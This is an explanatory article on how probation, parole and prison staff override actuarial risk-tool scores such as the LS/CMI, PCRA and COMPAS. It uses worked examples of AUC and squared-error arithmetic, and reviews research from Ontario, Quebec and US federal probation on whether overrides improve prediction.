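# Staff overrides of risk assessment scores in probation, parole and prisons

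## How risk tools set supervision levels and how staff override them

Probation, parole and prison services in many countries use actuarial risk tools, which add up scored items by a fixed rule to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. The total determines the person's risk level, such as low, moderate or high, and the level usually sets how closely staff supervise them. Most agencies also let staff replace the level with a different one, a decision called an override. Some agencies use "override" only for moves to a higher level and call a move to a lower one an "underride".

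MHS, which publishes the LS/CMI and its predecessor, the LSI-R, reports in *Level of Service Suite* (2026) that 195 organisations in North America use one of the two. Before such tools existed, officers judged risk from an interview or a case file, relying largely on what Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *The Predictive Validity of the LSI-R on a Sample of Offenders*, call intuition or "gut feelings". Overrides still let staff use that kind of judgement. Frechette and Lussier (2021) recount in *Betting Against the Odds* that supporters of statistical scoring added the override to the LSI-R so that staff could act on matters its items miss.

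### From 43 answers to a risk level

Don Andrews, James Bonta and Stephen Wormith developed the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI) in 2004. It takes 20 to 30 minutes, including the interview, according to the profile in the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Level of Service / Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)*.

Ray, an invented example, is 34 and has just started a year of probation for theft. His officer interviews him, checks his record and answers 43 yes-or-no items in eight groups, with one point for each yes. Ray scores 3 out of 8 for criminal history and 4 out of 9 for education and employment, since he left school early and has no job. He also scores 1 out of 4 for family and marital, 1 out of 2 for leisure, 1 out of 4 for companions, 1 out of 8 for alcohol and drugs, and 0 out of 4 each for procriminal attitudes and antisocial pattern. His total is 11.

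The LS/CMI user guide divides total scores into five risk levels: very low (0–4), low (5–10), moderate (11–19), high (20–29) and very high (30 or more). Ray's score of 11 makes him moderate risk. One fewer yes answer would have made him low risk, and he would need nine more to reach high.

The officer then completes further sections that don't count toward the total. These record whether certain items are present or absent, including a history of arson or sexual assault, money or immigration troubles, mental health problems and poor motivation. If the officer learns here that Ray lives with the victim of an earlier assault and still threatens her, his total stays at 11. An officer who doubts that total can raise or lower Ray's level in Section 6 of the form.

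The procedure for overriding a risk level depends on the agency. Under the San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *LS/CMI General/Override Procedure* (2019), from California, an officer emails a supervisor with a recommended level and a justification. A supervisor who agrees fills in Section 6 and flags the case in the county's records; one who refuses has to explain why. The county's listed grounds include continuing threats to a victim in the same home, officer safety, and information from police or treatment providers. An officer can also recommend a lower level when the fixed risk factors remain high but the changeable ones have improved. The county also allows temporary overrides, which last at most 90 days. In Oregon, the Department of Corrections' *Risk Assessment* rule requires an officer to record a reason, but the officer needs a supervisor's approval only if the local agency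 has chosen to require it.

The Quebec overrides that Frechette and Lussier studied were made at the start of the sentence, when an officer may know little about the person beyond the assessment.

### What a level decides

The most obvious effect of a supervision level on someone in the community is how often they must report. The Minnesota Department of Corrections' *Minnesota Adult Probation Standard of Supervision Policy (JRI Framework)* (2026), a draft with no effective date yet, sets minimum contact for five levels: administrative checks by phone, mail or an online portal at very low, quarterly contact at low, one in-person meeting a month at medium, two a month at high and one a week at very high. At medium, Ray would see his officer about twelve times a year. An override to high would raise that to about twenty-four, and an override to low would reduce the minimum to four contacts.

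Agencies attach different duties to the same level, though. At the very high level, the Kentucky Department of Corrections requires three contacts a month, while Minnesota's draft calls for one a week. The San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *Limited Supervision* (2019) procedure assigns everyone with an LS/CMI total of 19 or less to an administrative caseload. Ray's score of 11 would therefore bring him light supervision there but monthly meetings in Minnesota.

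Levels also govern access to programmes. *Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR) 3.0 Revalidation* (Zach Hamilton Consulting, 2025) lists eligibility for correctional programmes and intensity of supervision as common uses of these assessments. Prison staff use risk scores to place people at a suitable level of security, according to the review of the field in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010). West Virginia assesses every prisoner with the LS/CMI on entry and again each year, and uses the results for re-entry plans and parole decisions.

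These arrangements are based on the risk principle, which is that agencies should direct intensive supervision and treatment to higher-risk people and leave lower-risk people largely alone. One reason is that officers have limited time. Minnesota's schedule requires 52 meetings a year for one person at the very high level, as many as for thirteen people at the low level. Each needless move from low to medium adds eight meetings a year that an officer could have spent on someone more likely to reoffend. The other reason is that too much intervention can do harm. Lowenkamp and Bechtel cite several studies in which lower-risk people reoffended more after entering programmes with a higher-risk population, especially residential treatment. Those studies were of intensive programmes, so they are more relevant to a transfer to a residential unit than to one extra meeting a month.

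If staff mistakenly override Ray's score upward, he can therefore lose time and freedom, and intensive supervision might make him more likely to offend. He misses help that could have worked if they mistakenly override it downward, and other people are left exposed to the risk.

### Other tools, other cut-offs

The LSI-R, the PCRA and COMPAS recur throughout the research on overrides. United States federal probation officers use the PCRA, or Post Conviction Risk Assessment. COMPAS is a commercial system from Northpointe. The three tools' usual levels differ in number and cut-off.

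| Tool | What staff score | Risk levels |
|---|---|---|
| LS/CMI | 43 items, total 0–43 | very low 0–4, low 5–10, moderate 11–19, high 20–29, very high 30+ |
| LSI-R | 54 items, total 0–54 | low 0–13, low/moderate 14–23, moderate 24–33, moderate/high 34–40, high 41–54 |
| PCRA (before mid-2017) | 15 items, total 0–18 | low 0–5, low/moderate 6–9, moderate 10–12, high 13+ |
| COMPAS | an equation, converted to a rank of 1–10 | low 1–4, medium 5–7, high 8–10 |

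The LSI-R works much like the LS/CMI but has more items, which overlap on purpose. Under Idaho's *LSIR Scoring Guide* (2015), an officer who answers yes to "three or more prior adult convictions" must also answer yes to the two items before it, so a person with three convictions gets three points from these items. The PCRA figures come from *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020). Its data end in mid-2017 because the federal system then began using a separate measure of violence as well to set supervision levels.

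A COMPAS score ranks a person against a norm group, a large reference sample that Northpointe has sorted from lowest to highest and divided into ten roughly equal parts, or deciles. In an example from the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), someone at decile 4 appears less risky than 60 percent of the group and riskier than 30 percent. Each agency chooses its norm group, so a person's rank depends partly on that choice. The rank is not a probability of rearrest. When Lansing (2012), in *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, followed 16,303 probation cases for two years, police rearrested 22.8 percent of those at decile 4 and 64.1 percent of those at decile 10.

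Agencies choose the cut points that separate supervision levels, and they revise them. In *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)*, Hamilton, Ursino and Kim examined 131,899 Minnesota assessments and found that the tool consistently overpredicted risk in the state. A state working group now aims to have recalibrated cut points in place everywhere by July 2027, according to the Minnesota Department of Corrections' *Updates from Risk and Needs WG* (2026). An officer who moves someone down a level today may be making a change that the new cut points would make for everyone with a similar score.

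### Kinds of override

An upward override raises a person's supervision level, and a downward override lowers it. A policy override follows from an agency rule about a named category of people, while a discretionary override is the officer's own decision about one person.

In the federal system, as Cohen and colleagues describe it, the policy categories are people convicted of sex offences, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. To override the score for anyone else, the officer must write a comprehensive justification, and a supervisor must approve both kinds of override. The Orange County Probation Department's *Adult Risk/Needs Assessment and Reassessment Packet* (2021), from California, makes much the same distinction, using the terms "mandatory" and "discretionary". Agencies disagree about which reasons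 for an override can apply to a whole category. San Luis Obispo lets officers cite the gravity of an offence but doesn't let them apply that reason to a class of offences. Its example is sex offences, which the federal rules treat as a policy category.

If a federal officer moves a man with a PCRA score of 4 to the top supervision level because of a sex-offence conviction, the result tests the agency's rule and reveals little about the officer's judgement. A study that pools overrides required by policy with those chosen by officers will therefore mix the effects of the rules with the effects of officers' judgement.

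Some overrides have little to do with risk. Oregon's grounds include being in custody, in residential treatment or in a hospice. These circumstances change the supervision a person can use, but staff who cite them are not disputing the estimated risk of reoffending. Minnesota's draft standards also treat supervision level as related to risk but distinct from it. Researchers who check adjusted levels against later arrests treat every override as a prediction, which is not quite fair for some overrides.

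New York's version of COMPAS combines a recidivism score and a violence score in a grid with four possible recommendations. One of them, medium supervision "with override considerations to high", directs staff to consider an override. A third of the cases in Lansing's study received this recommendation. Police rearrested 47.0 percent of the people in this group within two years, compared with 32.3 percent of those recommended for medium supervision without the override wording and 57.3 percent of those recommended for high supervision.

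Staff can only raise a person who is at the lowest level and can only lower one who is at the highest, which skews the counts of upward and downward overrides when one of these levels holds more people than the other. Among the 259,571 people in the study by Cohen and colleagues, 31.7 percent started at the lowest PCRA level and 8.5 percent at the highest. If officers chose people at random and tossed a coin wherever both directions were open, about 62 percent of their overrides would still go up. A modest majority of upward overrides therefore does not prove that officers are cautious, although a very large majority would need an explanation beyond this skew.

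### Measuring accuracy

Researchers test whether overrides help by comparing how well the original and adjusted levels separate people who later reoffended from people who did not. They usually measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

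Five invented people are enough to work one out.

| Person | Reoffended? | Original level |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | high |
| Ben | yes | moderate |
| Carl | no | moderate |
| Dee | no | low |
| Eve | no | low |

Pairing each person who reoffended with each person who did not gives six pairs. Ana ranks above Carl, Dee and Eve, for three points. Ben ranks above Dee and Eve, for two more, and ties with Carl, for half a point. The AUC is 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92.

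Suppose an officer overrides Dee's level from low to high. Ana now only ties with her, Ben ranks below her, and the sum drops to 4 out of 6, which gives an AUC of 0.67. If the officer had raised Ben instead, all six pairs would be in the right order and the AUC would be 1. An override raises the AUC when it moves people towards the level that fits their later conduct.

Real tools have AUCs well below 0.92. Lowenkamp and Bechtel found an AUC of 0.644 for the LSI-R among Iowa probationers, so a person who reoffended had a 64.4 percent chance of scoring higher than one who did not. Lansing found an AUC of 0.71 for COMPAS. By the convention Lansing follows, values in the 0.60s are low to moderate, those around 0.70 are satisfactory, and those of 0.80 or more are strong. An officer could therefore do better or worse than the tool.

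The AUC depends only on the order in which people are ranked. If all five people move up one level, with Ana going to very high, every pair keeps its order, so the AUC stays at 0.92 even though everyone gets more supervision. A tool or a habit of overriding can therefore rank people tolerably well and still place too many of them too high. To detect that, researchers have to compare the actual reoffending rate at each level with the expected rate.

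Results also depend on how a study measures reoffending, or recidivism. Cohen and colleagues counted any felony or misdemeanour arrest within 24 months of the first assessment, but excluded arrests for breaking supervision rules (technical violations). Lansing counted the first felony or misdemeanour arrest that led to fingerprinting in the two years after probation began, and those two years included any time in jail, when the person had little chance to reoffend. Lowenkamp and Bechtel left out lesser misdemeanours. Jimenez and colleagues (2018) note that measures in probation research often can't be compared, so an AUC from one study is a poor benchmark for another. It is safer to compare original and adjusted levels for the same people, using the same outcome, although the override itself may change how someone behaves or how soon an officer notices.

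Researchers studying overrides have four questions to answer. The first is how often staff override scores and in which direction. In the studies that Frechette and Lussier reviewed, override rates ranged from 6.5 to 16.5 percent for adults in general and from 7.0 to 58.7 percent for young people. The second is whether the adjusted levels predict reoffending more or less accurately than the original ones. The third is who is affected, since overrides that barely change the overall AUC could still affect one group heavily. The fourth is what limits agencies set and whether those limits work. The Minnesota Department of Corrections' *Statewide Risk and Needs Assessment Policy*, also a draft, calls for a closer look when staff override more than 10 percent of cases, but that threshold doesn't measure whether the overrides were right.

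## Why an override might improve or worsen a prediction

The question of when to depart from a statistical prediction is older than any of the tools described so far. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked it in the title of a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* He was comparing two ways of predicting what people will do, statistical and clinical. In a 1996 review, Grove and Meehl define the statistical way as using an equation, graph or actuarial table to arrive at a probability, and the clinical way as reaching a subjective conclusion "in the head". An officer who overrides a score for reasons of their own replaces a statistical prediction with a clinical one.

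### The broken leg

Meehl imagines a sociologist who wants to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. An equation based on the professor's age, academic field and introversion gives a probability of 0.90. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now lower the probability. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the sociologist's sample, but the sociologist doesn't need a sample to know that a broken leg would probably keep the professor at home.

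The example works because the fact is not in the formula, it makes the outcome almost certain, and everyone understands why it does. Meehl thought that people who have a formula should depart from it when a case is that clear, and only very rarely otherwise.

*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) gives a corrections version of the broken leg, a person with a high score who is physically incapacitated. Many items on a tool like the LS/CMI concern a person's past, so the total can stay high after the person has lost the ability to commit most crimes. Facts that would justify raising a prediction as sharply are harder to find. Paralysis nearly rules out burglary, but hardly any single fact makes an arrest in the next two years nearly certain. A credible threat against a particular victim, like the one Ray might be making,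 is perhaps the closest. Meehl's argument therefore supports some downward overrides very well and most upward ones less well.

### Too many exceptions

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accepted that exceptions like the broken leg exist. But they argued that people who can override a formula's result find too many exceptions, so they make more mistaken changes than correct ones.

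Dawes and his co-authors describe a study by Leli and Filskov in which clinicians were in a position similar to that of a probation officer with a risk score. The clinicians used intelligence tests to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction. A statistical rule classified 83 percent of new cases correctly, while inexperienced and experienced clinicians working from the same data classified 63 and 58 percent correctly, respectively. When the clinicians also received the rule's conclusions, they improved to 68 and 75 percent, but they would have done better still by never disagreeing with the rule. Dawes and his co-authors add that clinicians who departed from the rule more sparingly might gain an advantage, though nobody had yet tested that properly.

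Grove and Meehl trace the wider comparison of formulas with judgement to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He tallied 21 factors for each parolee and compared the tally with the forecasts of prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

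Statistical prediction is usually at least as accurate as clinical prediction, which relies on a practitioner's judgment, but good practitioners can sometimes do better. William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies from health and psychology and found statistical prediction about 10 percent more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical prediction was substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. The two methods did about equally well in the rest. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies from 56 years of research on mental health practitioners and found a 13 percent advantage for statistical prediction in their most stringent set of comparisons.

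The gap between unstructured judgement and statistical instruments looks wider for reoffending. In *The Recent Past and Near Future of Risk and/or Need Assessment*, Andrews, Bonta and Wormith (2006) collected correlations between predictions and later offences, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across three reviews, the average correlation with reoffending in general was 0.10 for unstructured judgement and 0.42 for statistical instruments. Those reviews covered people with mental disorders and people convicted of sexual offences, so the figures may not carry over to an ordinary probation caseload. Andrews, Bonta and Wormith had also written the LS/CMI, so they had a stake in the comparison.

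These averages do not measure overrides directly. In most of the studies, the clinicians worked without a formula, whereas an officer starts from the score and keeps it in most cases. Cohen and colleagues point out that overriding a tool is not the same as relying on professional judgement alone. Still, the averages are a reason to expect that letting officers override scores freely will make predictions less accurate, and the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the opposite.

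### Why the authors of the tools kept discretion

Andrews, Bonta and Hoge, two of whom helped build the Level of Service tools, still included professional override among their four principles for classifying people, alongside risk, need and responsivity, in *Classification for Effective Rehabilitation* (1990). The need principle directs treatment at the problems that contribute to offending, and the responsivity principle fits the style of treatment to the person's motivation and way of learning. Professional override lets staff depart from the other three principles in a particular case.

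By 2006 Andrews, Bonta and Wormith were calling this principle "professional discretion" and describing it as permission to depart from the other principles "for stated reasons". That covers more than changing a risk level, since an officer could keep the level and choose a different kind of treatment. The principle also had less evidence behind it than the others, because meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had by then tested the risk and need principles and part of the responsivity principle, but not discretion.

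Frechette and Lussier describe the override as a compromise that Andrews and his colleagues adopted because they saw faults in both strict scoring and unstructured judgement. McCafferty reports in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* that supporters expect overrides to make a tool more accurate by adding facts it doesn't record, such as a young person's behaviour with officials or history of abuse by parents. These facts are much weaker grounds for an override than a broken leg. They are also common enough for researchers to collect and test, and developers could add them to the tool if they predict reoffending.

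There is also a practical reason to allow overrides. Cohen and colleagues found little benefit in federal overrides but do not recommend a ban. Officers who feel that a tool has displaced their judgement might ignore the level it gives, or adjust their answers to the items until they get the total they want. An open override at least keeps the original score on file, where a supervisor or researcher can compare it with the officer's choice.

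Some assessors avoid a clash between score and judgement by using structured professional judgement, in which they work through a list of risk factors and then form an overall view without adding up points. Andrews, Bonta and Wormith cite a review of people convicted of sexual offences in which this approach did better than unstructured judgement and worse than statistical tools. Orton and colleagues list later studies that support its overall ratings. Structured judgement can therefore help predict reoffending, but officers often decide on an override without any structure, even when the assessment before it was structured.

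### When a change of level reduces error

Squared error can be used to calculate how accurate an officer must be for an override to improve a prediction. Each risk level is treated as a forecast, p, equal to the usual reoffending rate at that level. Reoffending counts as 1 and not reoffending as 0, and the error for each person is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The error is therefore (1 − p)² for a person who reoffends and p² for a person who doesn't.

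If a share r of some group reoffends, the average error for the group is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = r(1 − r) + (p − r)².

The term r(1 − r) reflects how mixed the group's outcomes are, and no single forecast for the whole group can reduce it. The term (p − r)² is the squared distance between the forecast p and the group's true rate r. If staff move the group from a level with rate p₀ to one with rate p₁, only this distance changes, so the move reduces the error if and only if r is nearer to p₁ than to p₀. For an upward override, this means r has to be above the midpoint of the two rates.

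Suppose 20 percent of people at the moderate level reoffend and 40 percent of people at the high level do. Officers choose 100 people at the moderate level, including Ray, and raise them to high. The midpoint between the two rates is 30 percent.

| How many of the 100 reoffend | Average error if left at moderate | Average error if raised to high |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
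| 30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 35 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The row for 25 matters most in practice. The officers are right that their 100 people are more likely to reoffend than others at the moderate level. Raising them still makes the forecasts worse, because 25 percent is nearer to 20 than to 40. When the next level is much higher, someone can be riskier than the score suggests but not risky enough for the override to improve the forecast. A jump of two or three levels improves it only if the person's risk is higher still.

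The test is about groups, and some psychologists have objected to any use of group rates for individuals. Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes in a 1954 book, called it a "fatal non-sequitur" to conclude that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending because 80 percent of such delinquents do. In his view, each young person either will or won't reoffend. The algebra holds whether or not he was right. An officer who must give everyone in a group the same forecast makes the smallest total error by using the group's rate. If the officer can tell members apart, they have in effect divided the group into smaller ones, and the same test applies to each.

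The AUC has a similar but slightly different threshold. When staff move a small group up to the next level, the AUC rises if the group's reoffending rate exceeds the combined rate of everyone at the two levels. With 300 people at moderate and 100 at high in the example above, 100 of the 400 reoffend, so the threshold is 25 percent rather than 30. Moving up a group that reoffends at 27 percent would improve the ranking but make the forecasts less accurate. Studies that report only the AUC can therefore make upward overrides look slightly better than the squared-error test would, at least where the lower level holds more people.

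Federal figures allow a rough test of whether overrides improved predictions. Cohen and colleagues matched overridden people to people without an override on scores and background. The odds ratios they published for the people without an override imply two-year arrest rates of about 6, 18, 29 and 39 percent at the four PCRA levels. Moving a group up one level improves its prediction only if its arrest rate is above the midpoint between the two levels, and those midpoints are about 12, 23 and 34 percent. Among overridden people, the arrest rate was 7.0 percent for those who started at low, 18.7 percent for those at low/moderate and 27.9 percent for those at moderate. All three rates are below the midpoints, so on average even a move of one level was too much, and officers moved nearly half of the overridden people at the low level straight to high.

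One weakness of the trial is that it pools overrides that policy called for with those that officers chose themselves. Another is that the matching did not account for the type of offence. Closer supervision may also have prevented some arrests, but for the overrides to have improved the predictions, it would have had to lower the arrest rate among people originally scored as low risk from more than 12 percent to 7 percent.

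The same arithmetic shows how many needless overrides one justified override can offset. If a man at the high level is now too ill to leave his bed, and people in his condition reoffend at a rate of 2 percent, moving him to a low level with a 10 percent rate cuts the expected error by about 0.14. Raising an ordinary person from moderate to high without good reason adds 0.04. The justified override therefore outweighs three needless ones but not four. Officers don't have to be right every time for overrides to help overall, but they do have to find real exceptions often enough, and real exceptions are rare by definition.

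### Where overrides go wrong

An officer can fail the test by counting something already included in the score. Ray's total of 11 includes four points for education and employment. Suppose his officer raises him to high because he left school early and has no job. Other people with a total of 11 have the same number of yes answers, so those with steady jobs must have more problems in other areas, perhaps with drink or the company they keep. Ray's joblessness does distinguish him from people with lower totals, but his own total already reflects it. Cohen and colleagues call this double counting, and cite the legal scholar Melissa Hamilton's warning that a decision-maker can count a single incident more than once without noticing.

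*Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) found that, among 597 young people in Quebec, upward overrides were more common for those with higher scores in criminal history, peer relations, personality and attitudes. The tool already includes all four in its total score.

An officer whose reason for an override overlaps with an item on the form isn't necessarily double counting. Yes-or-no items ignore degree, and the LS/CMI gives every item one point whether it predicts strongly or hardly at all. Frechette and Lussier cite research in which more than half of its items did not significantly separate people who reoffended from people who didn't. An officer who thinks the tool gives too little weight to a severe addiction could be right. The way to find out is to check whether people with severe addictions reoffend more often than others with the same total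 score. If they do, the developers can give addiction more weight for everyone, which is better than relying on individual officers to adjust for it.

Overrides also worsen predictions when they rest on facts that have little to do with reoffending. In the table's first row, the 100 people whom officers move up reoffend at the usual moderate rate, so moving them up increases the error from 0.16 to 0.20. Andrews, Bonta and Wormith class the seriousness of the current offence, emotional distress, major mental disorder and poor physical health as minor risk factors at best. Several of these can make an officer uneasy in an interview. Frechette and Lussier note earlier studies in which the factors behind overrides differed from the factors that predicted new offences. Poor physical health generally predicts little, but in the rare case of real incapacity it is a good reason to override the score,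 like the broken leg.

Overrides can also worsen predictions by making them inconsistent. Dawes, Faust and Meehl observe that a formula always gives the same answer for the same data, while a person's answer can shift with tiredness, a recent bad case or the order in which they learn the facts. Two officers can also have different thresholds for an override. In the earlier example, 25 of 100 people reoffend. If half the officers raise such people and the other half leave them at moderate, for reasons unrelated to risk, the average error is 0.20, compared with 0.19 if every officer had left them at moderate. If 35 of the 100 reoffend, the same split gives 0.24, compared with 0.23 if every officer had raised them. Whichever rule is better, applying it half the time at random is worse than always applying it. Differences between officers would be harmless only if they reflected real differences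 between the people being supervised. Officers can also be inconsistent when they score items, but there they are at least answering the same questions.

### Grave offences and management needs

Frechette and Lussier doubt the assumption made so far that the purpose of an override is to predict reoffending. In Quebec, they found that upward overrides were concentrated among people with low scores whose current conviction was for a violent or sexual crime. They argue that officers were often using the override to arrange closer supervision, not to dispute the chance of a new offence. On this reading, officers judged that a label based on general reoffending didn't suit someone whose next offence, if there was one, might be an assault, and the seriousness of that offence mattered more to them than its probability. The study relied only on files, and Frechette and Lussier acknowledge that patterns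 in files can't show what officers were thinking.

Staff can be right to override a score because of how serious a possible offence would be. Suppose one man has a 40 percent chance of another shoplifting charge and a second has a 4 percent chance of committing a serious assault. If the shoplifting counts as one unit of harm and the assault as fifty, the expected harm is 0.4 units for the first man and 2.0 for the second, so it is sensible to watch the second man more closely. A researcher who counts any arrest as a failure would mark that decision as a mistake, because the man whose risk level staff raised was ten times less likely to reoffend.

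This is a valid defence of some overrides that fail the squared-error test. It also covers an officer who raises a level because court-ordered electronic monitoring takes more staff time. Cohen and colleagues question whether workload should change anyone's level, but their objection concerns how an agency organises its work and has no bearing on accuracy.

This defence still depends on how likely the serious offence is. If an assault would do fifty times the harm of the shoplifter's offence, gravity justifies ranking the second man higher only if people like him have more than a 0.8 percent chance of committing one. Fear can distort estimates of that chance. Frechette and Lussier cite research on dread, the tendency to give frightening and rare events more weight than ordinary and likely ones, and they see signs of it in these overrides. Cohen and colleagues report that many officers in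 the federal system regard people convicted of sex offences as untreatable and want to "err on the side of caution". Yet federal research has found that many of these people are rearrested at lower rates than the rest of the caseload, and that the PCRA can predict their general and violent reoffending.

That finding weakens the idea that general tools fail to predict serious offences. So does a review cited by Andrews, Bonta and Wormith, in which general scales predicted sexual violence at least as well as instruments designed to predict it, though they thought this result needed further study. Researchers can also test whether officers are good at spotting people who may do serious harm by measuring violent or sexual reoffending instead of any arrest. If officers are good at this, the adjusted levels should predict those offences better than the original levels do, even where they predict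 arrests in general less well.

The seriousness of a possible offence does not excuse double counting, and different officers should still respond in the same way to people who pose the same grave threat. It also does not make the adjusted level a better estimate of risk. Someone who later reads "high risk" in a file, such as a parole board member, may think the person is likely to reoffend, when the officer meant that a new offence would be terrible or that the electronic tag needs checking. An agency can prevent that misunderstanding by leaving the risk level as scored and recording the supervision level, and the reason for it, separately.

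## Adult case records from Ontario and Quebec

Researchers can use Ontario's case records to test whether risk levels predict violent and sexual offences better after staff adjust them. Quebec's records allow a narrower test. Canadian provinces run probation and handle prison sentences of less than two years, so neither province's records cover people serving longer prison terms.

### Comparing two levels for the same person

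When an officer overrides a risk score, the file keeps both the level based on the score and the level the officer chose. Years later, a researcher can look up the subsequent convictions of everyone staff assessed in a given period and calculate one AUC for the original levels and another for the final levels. The officers made these decisions in their ordinary work, and a province can supply tens of thousands of cases.

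Orton and colleagues compared three ratings of the same people in Ontario: the total score, the original level and the adjusted level. Only the comparison between the two levels isolates the effect of the override. Converting a score to a level loses information, because Ray, with 11 points, and someone with 19 are both rated moderate risk. A level will therefore usually have a lower AUC than the score behind it, even if no officer changes it. Comparing the adjusted level with the raw score wrongly attributes to officers a loss caused by the cut points.

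Closer supervision may have prevented some offences, making correct upward overrides look like mistakes. The design can't rule this out, however large the sample. Frechette and Lussier cite research in which people whose risk level officers had raised saw their probation officers more often, and had more intensive treatment, than others with the same original level. They warn researchers against treating low reoffending among these people as proof of poor judgement.

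### Sexual offences in Ontario's 2004 cohort

Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, used a 2004 cohort of 26,450 people, 1,905 of whom had been convicted of a sexual offence. In 2001, Ontario had adopted a policy of reserving its closest supervision for the people most at risk of reoffending, so an upward override was supposed to mark someone as one of them.

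According to the summary by Cohen and colleagues, officers overrode the risk level for 35.1 percent of people convicted of sexual offences and 15.1 percent of the others. Across the cohort, they raised the level for 14.9 percent of people and lowered it for 1.6 percent, or about nine increases for every decrease.

The scores that officers were overriding predicted reoffending fairly well. Among people convicted of sexual offences, Wormith and colleagues found an AUC of 0.77 for reoffending of any kind, 0.74 for violent reoffending and 0.74 for sexual reoffending. The tool was about as accurate for this group as for everyone else. Its scores, which draw on questions about jobs, friends and drinking, ranked people by risk of sexual reoffending about as well as by risk of violence in general, though an officer might reasonably doubt that such questions could help predict a sexual offence.

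The figure for sexual reoffending is the least certain of the three because so few people in this group committed a new sexual offence. Only 3.7 percent did, or about 71 people, while 44.1 percent reoffended in some way and 12.3 percent violently. The usual formula gives a margin of error of roughly 0.07 on either side of 0.74, so the score was still clearly better than chance.

The risk levels predicted every measured kind of reoffending less well after officers changed them, which is evidence against the idea that officers were seeing danger the tool had missed. Even a small chance of a sexual offence could justify close supervision, but that reasoning applies to the whole group, and officers raised the levels of only some people in it. Those people should at least have tended to be the ones more likely to commit another serious offence, in which case the adjusted levels would have predicted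 those offences more accurately.

Wormith and colleagues found that the loss was greatest for people convicted of sexual offences, and they attribute it to officers raising risk levels excessively. Part of the difference between the groups may reflect how much more often officers overrode the scores of people convicted of sexual offences. The AUC compares pairs of people, and an override can change the order only in a pair that includes someone with an override. If officers override 15.1 percent of a group regardless of who goes on to reoffend, about 28 percent of its pairs include such a person. At 35.1 percent, about 58 percent do. Equally poor judgement in both groups would therefore have caused a larger loss in the group with more overrides, so the larger loss doesn't prove that officers judged people convicted of sexual offences less well.

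Wormith and colleagues also examined which characteristics were associated with overrides and which with reoffending. The two sets often differed, and officers had used characteristics that were unrelated to risk. If anything, this kind of comparison understates officers' errors, because it doesn't detect double counting.

The same three researchers published another article in 2015, on the LS/CMI and Aboriginal people in Canada. Cohen and colleagues report that the correlation between risk level and reoffending fell after overrides among both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people, for general and for violent offences. The two groups in that article also add up to 26,450, so it is almost certainly a second analysis of the same cohort. It shows that the drop wasn't confined to one group, but it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result.

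### How much accuracy overrides can cost

Orton and colleagues later studied 40,539 people whom Ontario staff had assessed with the LSI-OR, the province's own Level of Service tool. Staff overrode 15.4 percent of the risk levels, and 94.1 percent of those overrides were upward, which means they raised the level for roughly 5,900 people and lowered it for 370. This skew is far too large to arise just because people at the lowest level can only be moved up. Random overrides would have been upward 94.1 percent of the time only if at least 88 percent of the caseload had started at the lowest level.

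The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the scores and original levels did. Orton and colleagues also found that the use of overrides varied with gender, race and offence, and they call for more caution and consistency.

Wormith co-wrote all of these Ontario articles and, according to a note in the 2021 article, received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI. Evidence that the scores work better without overrides is good publicity for the scores. But the override is also part of the product, and Wormith had included professional discretion among the principles of assessment in 2006. The financial interest therefore doesn't clearly favour one result, though it is a reason to value results from researchers elsewhere.

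Any fall in the AUC across a whole caseload will look small, because officers leave most people at the level the tool assigned. With 15.4 percent of levels overridden, about 72 percent of pairs contain nobody whose level has changed. An invented caseload of 1,000 people shows what a small fall can mean. The tool rates 400 people low, 300 moderate and 300 high, and the reoffending rates in these groups are 10, 30 and 60 percent. The original levels have an AUC of 0.759. Officers then raise 150 people from low to moderate.

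| How many of the 150 reoffend | AUC of the adjusted levels | AUC of the override decision alone |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.738 | 0.426 |
| 25 | 0.755 | 0.450 |
| 33 | 0.768 | 0.468 |

In the first row, the officers do no better than chance at choosing whom to raise. The people they raise reoffend at the same 10 percent rate as everyone else rated low risk. The officers put 135 people who won't reoffend under closer supervision, and the AUC falls by only 0.021.

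Overrides that add nothing to prediction can therefore move one person in seven to a higher level and still lower the AUC by only one or two hundredths, so a loss that small doesn't show that overrides are harmless. In a sample as large as Ontario's, thousands of people could be moved to a higher level with no gain in prediction. The loss has little effect on how well the agency ranks its caseload as a whole, and an agency that cares only about that could ignore it.

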